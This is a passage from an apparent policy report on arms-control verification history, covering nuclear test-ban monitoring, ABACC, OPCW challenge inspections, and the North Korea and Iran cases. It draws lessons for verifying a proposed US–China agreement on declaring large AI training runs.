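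Technology also changes what a host can hide. Belmar might use new methods to conceal forbidden drones, in which case Arden will want more intrusive inspections. Belmar might also use them to shield permitted secrets during a visit, which makes inspections safer for the host. Most concealment methods can probably serve both purposes, so their effect on the chances of a deal is hard to predict.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* applies these tests to four technologies, and small satellites do best. Nearly 1,000 satellites weighing ten kilograms or less were operating by April 2021, most owned by companies and universities, and by 2020 one company was selling images that showed details 50 centimetres across. A government can use commercial pictures to accuse a rival without exposing its own spy satellites. Commercial pictures also make some inspections less dangerous, because Belmar loses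 little by telling inspectors where a base is if anyone can buy a photograph of it. But a country that is cheating can buy the same photographs to learn what satellites miss.

Drones help in the same way as satellites if Arden can use them without Belmar's consent. But if Belmar has to let them fly over its bases, it will worry about where else they might fly and what sensors they carry. A 3D printer can make forbidden parts in a small workshop, but it also produces digital records that inspectors could check or spies could steal.

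The assessment is most pessimistic about using artificial intelligence to analyse what monitors collect. Software could search far more images and records than human analysts can, which would improve unilateral monitoring. But Belmar can't be sure what the software will infer from data collected inside its factory, and Arden is unlikely to show Belmar its best programs. Delivery times and electricity readings that seem harmless separately might together reveal how many drones the factory could build in a war.

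Belmar also has to consider that Arden can analyse copied data again years later, using software that does not exist yet, whereas a human inspector's access ends when the inspector leaves. Belmar might therefore insist that the analysis run only on a computer inside its own borders and that Arden take home only the answer. Arden would then need a way to check that Belmar had not tampered with the computer.

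## Whether scientists can go ahead of diplomats

Engineers could start work on that tamper-proof computer before Arden and Belmar agree on a cap, or even on whether they want one. Diplomats could then learn whether this kind of check is possible before they sign a treaty that depends on it. The longest trial of this approach is the attempt to ban nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed a monitoring network in 1958, five years before governments signed a partial test ban and 38 years before they signed a complete one.

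### The Geneva experts

In 1957 American and Soviet diplomats both suggested a test ban as a manageable first step in arms control. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a ban before political talks began. Khrushchev at first called this a delaying tactic and said that experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted in May 1958. Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters the American scientists would treat detection as a purely technical matter and probably need no political guidance.

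The American government also had political reasons for proposing the meeting. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), it wanted to reduce public opposition to its own tests that summer and find out whether Moscow would really accept controls. Eisenhower acted on Dulles's advice alone, without working out what the United States would do if the experts succeeded.

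The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. The Soviet delegation first tried to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegation refused, and the scientists then discussed four ways of detecting an explosion: pressure waves in air or water, radioactive debris, radio signals, and seismic waves in the ground.

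Political concerns affected even the method of collecting debris. Western scientists wanted to use aircraft because debris reached ground stations late and in small amounts. Soviet scientists insisted that ground stations were enough, probably because their government feared spy flights. After several weeks they agreed that a country's own aircraft could collect samples over its territory along fixed routes, with foreign observers on board.

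Underground tests caused the most difficulty. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Seismologists could therefore identify many earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved, but they needed clear readings from at least five stations. Two American physicists calculated that a network would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of one-kiloton underground explosions, compared with the 100 to 110 stations the Soviet delegation had proposed.

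The two sides compromised by designing the network for underground explosions of five kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Fifteen to 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with about 30 specialists. The experts expected the network to identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, or two to eight a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have to visit the sites to look for new tunnels or drill for radioactive material.

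James Fisk, the physicist who led the Western delegation, tried to find out whether Washington considered this an acceptable risk, but got no answer. He also suggested a report describing three possible networks and what each could detect, but the Soviet delegation would accept only a report that recommended a single network. As a result, scientists with almost no instructions chose how large a secret test the United States might have to tolerate.

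The meeting also gave each side a chance to judge the other's intentions. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account in a CIA journal, Scoville says that many Americans arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break. They changed their minds when Soviet scientists pressed for a network sensitive to one-kiloton explosions and accepted foreign staff, observers on aircraft and the principle of inspection. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the network the Soviet scientists first proposed could not have identified such small explosions underground. But Scoville also predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a halt in testing rather than risk being caught violating it. Moscow did openly abandon the halt in August 1961, after nearly three years in which neither side had tested.

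### New data and old loyalties

The Geneva experts had based their estimates for underground tests on a single nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic signals. Fisk considered these data much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. In January 1959, two months into the diplomatic talks, the Americans announced that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the experts had thought.

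American scientists also found a possible way to hide a test, called decoupling. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. The theory suggested that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, had told the 1958 conference that decoupling would not work. In 1959 he defended the new theory alongside Albert Latter, who had helped develop it and opposed a ban.

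Scientists from the two sides met again in November 1959 to discuss the new data. They needed to know how strong a seismic signal an explosion of a given size would produce. Seismologists express this strength as a magnitude, *M*, and each whole step means ground movement ten times as large. With *Y* as the size of the explosion in kilotons, the Americans proposed

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet scientists proposed

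*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 20-kiloton explosion the formulas give nearly the same answer, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly affected how many natural events inspectors might confuse with a test. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets estimated 3,000, and the 1958 conference had used 10,000.

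The Soviet scientists got a higher magnitude partly by leaving out some readings. They argued that two Californian stations gave values too low, and that no station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion was reliable. The American statistician John Tukey replied that almost any other statistician would find this way of choosing data very peculiar. The two sides also quarrelled over the quality of the American seismographs, and the meeting ended without agreement.

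After the 1958 conference Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists would find a common language once a problem was put in scientific terms. But Barth finds that in 1959 every scientist's position matched his nationality. There is no sign in the records, however, that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree. Bethe's change of mind is good evidence that some scientists accepted the physics even when it hurt their cause. The data were thin enough to allow several readings, and each delegation was more willing to accept the one that suited its government.

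Later research showed that the Americans had been too pessimistic about earthquakes. They had estimated that the Soviet Union had about 600 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, using records from 1932 and 1936. By 1962 better records had reduced the estimate to 170. Seismographs also became five to ten times more sensitive when scientists placed them in deep holes. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the Geneva experts had done about as well as anyone could with the evidence they had.

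Jacobson and Stein are more critical of the decision to tie the negotiations to one network so early. Governments could have accepted fewer inspections in exchange for more monitoring posts, but Soviet diplomats treated the 1958 report as settled, which left little room for such trades. Fisk's proposal to list several networks might have avoided this. But Jacobson and Stein also think a divided American government might never have begun negotiating without the report.

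### Three inspections or seven

In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer to accept three inspections a year, which scientists later helped to revive. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, one of a series of private meetings between scientists from both sides, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic seismographs. These "black boxes", as they were soon known, would reduce the need for foreign staff and inspections.

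That October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, spoke in Washington to Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts in Geneva. Wiesner said that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably ask for fewer than the 12 it then wanted. Khrushchev apparently took reports of this and another conversation to mean that three would be enough. On 19 December he wrote to Kennedy offering two or three a year. The Americans said their ambassador had mentioned eight to ten.

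In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections. Khrushchev later told Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three on the understanding that this would produce a treaty. He felt betrayed and thought he could not ask them for more. Private talks between scientists had restarted the negotiations but had also left the two governments with different ideas of what the Americans had offered.

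Moscow saw three inspections as a political concession. Its negotiators said that instruments could monitor a ban without visits, and that they had accepted inspections only because Kennedy needed them to win over the Senate. Each visit also gave foreigners a chance to spy. Khrushchev wanted the inspectors to travel in Soviet aircraft with screened windows and to carry no cameras.

Washington wanted seven visits a year to deter cheating. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, argued that a country would have to save one or two visits for the end of the year, so a quota of three might leave it only one for most of the year. The inspection game described earlier partly supports him, because a cheat has less to gain under seven visits than under three. But the American figure did not come from a calculation. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, would reportedly have accepted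 six, Wiesner thought five would be enough, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered seven too few. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both governments' numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

Nobody knew how useful a single inspection would be, either. In March 1963 the American scientists working on inspection methods told Congress that they could not estimate how likely inspectors were to identify a real test. They had not yet tried their methods in a field exercise. They also admitted that a careful violator could probably leave no proof.

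The details of the inspections mattered as much as their number. The United States wanted inspectors to have up to 60 days to search as much as 500 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The country that demanded the inspection would supply the team's leader and more than half its technical staff. The Americans also wanted seven black boxes on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides had at least agreed that each country would run its own seismic stations and send the data to an international centre.

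Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until the Americans accepted their number of inspections, but the Americans would not settle on a number without knowing the procedures first. The Americans had the better argument, because three visits with the right to drill might reveal more than seven without it.

Even a compromise at five inspections might not have produced a treaty. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark estimated that at most 57 senators would support the American proposal for seven inspections, ten short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections.

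### The ban that needed no inspectors

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out inspections and proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Moscow on 15 July. The American delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, in case a complete ban was still possible. He could not arrange a meeting with Soviet seismologists, who were all said to be out of town or busy. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

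Governments left underground tests out of the partial ban because these seemed to require inspections. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's territory. The partial ban would also end most radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm, while letting both weapons programmes continue. Albert Gore, an American senator, had recommended a ban on atmospheric tests in November 1958 for some of the same reasons. The argument over earthquakes had taken up much of the five years before governments signed the treaty, but they did not need it to write a treaty that left out underground tests.

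### Twenty years of practice

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group had no treaty to negotiate, so its members could test ideas without committing their governments. In its first large trial, in 1984, 37 countries sent measurements from 75 stations over weather services' communications network. In a second trial, in 1991, participants exchanged much fuller recordings. In 1995 the group began running a prototype network continuously, with a data centre near Washington.

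*Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), a report on a meeting of officials and specialists, attributes the group's success partly to continuity. The group had only two chairmen in twenty years and did not have to renew its mandate every year. Its members also worked together between formal sessions and carried on when the diplomats were deadlocked. They had much more trouble separating science from politics when they discussed on-site inspections.

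The group was better placed than the experts of 1958, who had seven weeks and data from one underground test. By the 1990s seismologists had recordings of well over a thousand such tests. The group could also try out a procedure and change it if it failed, whereas the Geneva report became a negotiating position almost as soon as the experts finished it.

The negotiations that produced a complete ban began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The negotiators could build on a design for a monitoring network that had already been tested. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations, including 170 seismic ones, and uses three of the four methods that the Geneva experts chose in 1958. Its network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, even the first, which was smaller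 than a kiloton.

The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India objected mainly because the treaty set no timetable for the existing nuclear powers to disarm, and better seismic monitoring could not resolve that objection.

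Doubts about detection did matter in the United States, where the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape notice and that the country might one day need to test its ageing warheads. The network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted again. The scientists gave governments a common set of facts and a working design, which probably saved years of negotiation, but they could not make governments want the ban.

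Daley proposes similar joint tests for monitoring AI but calls the group an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within established arms-control institutions. Governments were unwilling to negotiate for much of that time, so a group with a narrower task might finish sooner.

### The accusation against China

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban treaty's organisation in Vienna, said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Another American official then cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. The organisation confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they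 were too weak to determine their cause from these data alone.

The network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. If it detected nothing, that would be strong evidence that no large, undisguised test had taken place, but it could not rule out a much smaller test or one in a cavity, which the treaty also bans. In 1959 the scientists argued about the same gap between what a treaty would ban and what a network could detect, though the explosions in question were much larger.

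Inspectors might have found more, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Some of the radioactive gases that inspectors would look for also decay within weeks or months, and the public accusation came more than five years after the alleged test.

### A rehearsal with a pretend warhead

In 2007 Britain and Norway began another kind of joint technical work, to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and the British playing the inspectors, so that Britain did not have to show the Norwegians a real weapon. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

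The two countries jointly built an information barrier that would reveal only whether the object matched its declaration. The inspectors also used tags and seals to track the object through dismantling. Because both sides designed the instrument, each could check it for hidden sensors or rigged readings before any secrets were at risk. Seals can show that an object leaving one room is the same one that entered the next, but not that it was a genuine warhead to begin with, so a host could still present a convincing fake for dismantling and keep the real weapon.

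## Who inspects, who judges and what follows a violation

Suppose an inspector finds a broken seal on a crate of drones in Belmar. If she works for Arden, Belmar may claim that she broke it herself. That claim is harder to believe if she works for an international agency, but then Arden may not hear about the seal until the agency decides to report it. Someone also has to judge whether the seal was broken by accident, and someone has to decide what to do if it was not.

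### Whose inspectors

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish three arrangements for inspection. The parties can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. About thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. The parties can also create a new inspectorate by treaty, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Or they can give the task to an existing body, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA.

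In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues use data on 99 provisions for checking compliance in agreements from 1959 to 2015, collected by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. They find that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 provisions in bilateral agreements. Their percentages imply that, of the 38 provisions in agreements with more than two members, 20 also relied on the parties, ten on a body created by the treaty and eight on an outside body. Treaty-created and outside bodies therefore handled about 47% of the multilateral provisions.

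Much of this difference comes from the number of parties. Two states need only one inspection team each. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and if each inspected every other, there would be 37,056 pairings of inspector and host. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral staff's findings as politically motivated. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of parties that inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues find that institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while rival states examine particular items more closely.

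The two analyses agree on the number of provisions but not on the number of agreements. Chennery and colleagues give 31, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same database, also gives 31, so that figure is probably right.

A more serious limitation is that the database contains only agreements that governments signed. If negotiations failed because of a dispute over who would inspect, the proposed arrangement does not appear. Baruch's international Authority, for example, is missing. The figures show what negotiators chose when they succeeded, but without failed negotiations for comparison, they can't show whether those choices helped them reach agreement.

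Wan and colleagues score the agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification is. The two START treaties and the intermediate-range missile treaty score between 54 and 59, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scores 49, and the Biological Weapons Convention scores 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow could each demand the same access from the other. The Iran deal does not fit that explanation, since only Iran had to admit inspectors. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they measure the verification an agreement provides for, whether or not anyone uses it.

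### A joint agency for two neighbours

Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a body created by treaty. In the early 1980s neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each was secretly learning to enrich uranium. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987, each telling the other government before the public. In July 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, around the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney returned the invitation the following year.

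These visits took place before the two governments agreed to any limits, as Eisenhower's flights would have. They caused less alarm because the host invited the visitors and decided what they saw. The binding terms came later, in July 1991, when the two governments signed an agreement at Guadalajara, Mexico, that both banned nuclear explosives and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check the ban. In December they and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA, which inspects the same plants as ABACC.

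Argentina and Brazil each report their nuclear material to their joint agency, ABACC, in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most inspectors normally work for their own country's nuclear authorities, but they answer to ABACC during an inspection. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other can suspend or end it.

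A commission with two members from each side can easily deadlock, so the IAEA's involvement is valuable. The IAEA takes ABACC's work into account but has to reach its own conclusions. Its involvement also revived the problem of protecting secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind the panels hiding the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende. Brazil and the IAEA settled on better access to the surrounding pipes and valves, so inspectors could check the flow of uranium without learning how the centrifuges worked.

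The joint agency has lasted 35 years, but its founders had an easier task than Arden and Belmar. Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule, and they were setting up a common market in the same year they founded the agency. They also thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminated against states without nuclear weapons, and the joint agency let them show restraint without joining it. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their experience is good evidence that two governments can preserve trust by inspecting each other through a shared agency, but weaker evidence that enemies could create trust that way.

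### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. Its members created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors and is based in The Hague. The inspectors monitored the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. They also visit chemical factories.

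The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on challenge inspections to deal with undeclared weapons. Any member can demand one at any place on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-state executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A suspected state therefore can't block an inspection with the support of just a few powerful allies. The host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

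No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states do not use this right against a violator that has a great power as its patron, but they offer no evidence. Syria partly fits the claim, since it used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013 and Russia repeatedly protected it in the Security Council. But Russia alone could not have stopped a challenge inspection. Its protection would have mattered afterwards, when other governments wanted to punish Syria. The claim also doesn't explain why nobody has challenged a member without such a patron.

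The risks to the accuser probably matter more. A government has to name a site and give its reasons, which may reveal an intelligence source. A careful violator may be able to remove the evidence in four and a half days and then present the empty building as proof of innocence. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. OPCW members have found less confrontational methods. The organisation set up a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, and in 2018 members gave the organisation the power to identify attackers. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

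An unused right to demand a challenge inspection could still deter cheating if governments thought someone might invoke it. That becomes harder to believe each year that nobody does. According to Chennery and colleagues, nine of the 13 challenge provisions in the database have an institution carry out the inspection. That may make the result more credible, but a state still has to make the accusation.

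The Stockholm Document of 1986 handled this better, because its yearly quota soon made military inspections routine. Arden and Belmar could likewise allow each other a few challenge inspections a year and expect to use them all, so that a request would no longer imply an accusation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that under a future AI treaty, unusual readings from computing facilities should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no party has to accuse another. The parties would instead have to agree, when negotiating the treaty, on which readings count as unusual and how many false alarms they can tolerate. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to hire, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

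### After detection

In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would introduce conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. His announcement revealed the violation without any inspection. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, several times what Versailles allowed.

Iklé (1961), in *After Detection—What?*, argued that planners who concentrated on detecting violations had neglected how to respond to them. He argued that a government should know before it signs an agreement whether it will be able to respond politically and militarily to a violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still considered how to respond the fundamental question about compliance.

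The answer depends on who judges a suspected violation, which differs widely between agreements:

| Agreement | Who inspects | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | The other party | Each government, with complaints to a joint commission | Withdrawal or a matching response |
| Argentina–Brazil | Inspectors from the other country, working for ABACC | The joint commission and both governments; the IAEA separately | Suspension or termination; the IAEA can go to the Security Council |
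| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW staff | The member states, voting | Loss of rights, joint measures, referral to the United Nations |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA staff | The IAEA's board of 35 states, voting | Loss of IAEA assistance, report to the Security Council |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, technical staff do most of the early work. They compare what a state has declared with what inspectors have measured, and then with other sources such as news reports, trade records and scientific papers (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A state that wants to hide a plant has to keep all of these sources consistent. If the staff find inconsistencies, they report them to the IAEA's board, where governments vote on whether the state has broken its agreement. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and each of its five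 permanent members has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the dust to laboratories. One form of plutonium slowly turns into the element americium, so the proportion of americium in a speck of dust shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions.

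American satellite photographs showed two sites nearby that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which allows the agency to go beyond the places a state has declared. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on an enemy's intelligence. In March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

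Detection and judgement had taken less than a year, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. In May it only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply, with China abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, while it held talks with Washington. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements they needed to work out how much plutonium it had made.

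The United States considered bombing the reactor but negotiated instead. Under an agreement signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. It did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced. By postponing the dispute that had caused the crisis, the negotiators got a freeze that stopped plutonium production at the site for eight years. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which inspectors did not monitor under the freeze, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, before they had ever seen inside the waste sites, and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003.

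The next attempt broke down over how to check a declaration. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and agreed the following year, in talks with five other governments, to disable its plutonium facilities and declare its nuclear programmes. It delivered a declaration in June 2008 and blew up its reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The United States then asked for a verification protocol that would let inspectors visit any site, declared or not, and take samples. Graphite samples from the reactor's core could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made in total.

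The United States had promised to take North Korea off its list of states that sponsor terrorism, but it delayed this until the two sides agreed on verification. North Korea stopped disabling its facilities in August and began to restore them. In October American officials said they had reached an understanding that included sampling, though part of the understanding was only spoken, and Washington then removed North Korea from the list. In November North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, documents and interviews with technicians. The talks failed in December. The following April North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and in May it tested a second bomb.

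This case counts against settling the limits first. By the time the parties discussed samples, North Korea had received one of its main rewards, and if it kept the same facilities, it could bargain with them again later. But the United States might not have got samples even if it had withheld its concession. North Korea already had a bomb, and its leader, Kim Jong Il, had reportedly had a stroke that August, which may have made his officials less willing to take risks.

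### Iran's 24 days

To prevent both stalling and vetoes, the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers set up a procedure for access to any undeclared place that worried the IAEA. If Iran's explanation did not satisfy the agency, the agency could request access and give its reasons in writing. The two then had 14 days to agree on an inspection or another way to resolve the concern, as Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains.

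If they failed, the question went to a joint commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union, which had seven days to decide by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access. But the commission could choose a solution without an inspection. The Israeli research institute INSS pointed out that only the IAEA could start the process, so a government with suspicions had to convince the agency first. The IAEA was not a party to the deal and worked under its own legal authority, the Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted.

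If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them.

The deal failed because Iran lost its relief from US sanctions. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed them, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the additional access that went beyond its basic safeguards agreement, and inspectors could no longer monitor the workshops where it made centrifuges. In September 2025, UN sanctions returned under the deal's terms after Britain, France and Germany complained. Nobody could veto their return, but the sanctions still depended on governments to enforce them, and Russia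 and China rejected their legality.

The IAEA separately investigated uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Israel must have planned the attack long before the vote, but an Iranian official could easily conclude from the sequence that inspections lead to air strikes.

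The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and that Iran passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026.

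Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and the IAEA had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Enriched further, this material would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but can't confirm it. In early 2026 it could only study commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

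In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead and he was working on the details. This was another agreement in principle that left the checks for later, and inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites by September. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), called the move "an exercise in futility". Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the council.

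By then Iran had little left to lose from a finding against it, because the UN sanctions were back and its enrichment plants were in ruins. The earlier condition for deterrence applies only if a government can avoid the penalty by complying. If Iran expects more bombing whatever it does, better detection gives it no reason to cooperate.

Iranian officials also told the board that admitting inspectors would be dangerous because the United States could use the agency's information to choose targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, by the pro-government Iranian outlet ABNA24. This danger is more plausible now than when inspectors were visiting plants whose locations were public. Inspectors now need to find the surviving uranium, and its location is what someone planning another strike would most like to know. But a government secretly building a bomb would make the same argument.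 Damage and danger at the bombed sites also can't fully explain Iran's conduct, because 13 of its declared facilities escaped the June 2025 strikes. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

The two sides now also disagree about whether inspections or a new agreement should come first. The United States and its European allies say that Iran's safeguards agreement already requires it to admit inspectors. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Western governments have the better legal argument, since the obligation does not depend on a new deal, but they have few penalties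 left to impose short of another war.

On 13 November the IAEA suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had told the board on the first day of the bombing in 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants him to condemn the countries that did.

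## What a US–China agreement on AI could verify, and how far the talks have got

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and no agreement lets either of them check what the other is building. Whether such checks could work depends on the rule they would enforce. Daley, whose comparison with the test ban talks appeared earlier, proposes a deliberately demanding rule as an example.

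An AI developer creates a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. The size of a run is the total number of calculations it uses, called its compute. Under Daley's rule, the two governments would declare in advance any run above an agreed size and let a monitor follow it. Failing to declare such a run would be a violation.

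Each country would get warning of what the other was about to build, much as the Stockholm Document gave European governments notice of each other's military exercises, but neither would have to stop building anything. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical office run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips. If the figures did not match, the office could ask for managed access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on which breaches mattered and how they would respond.

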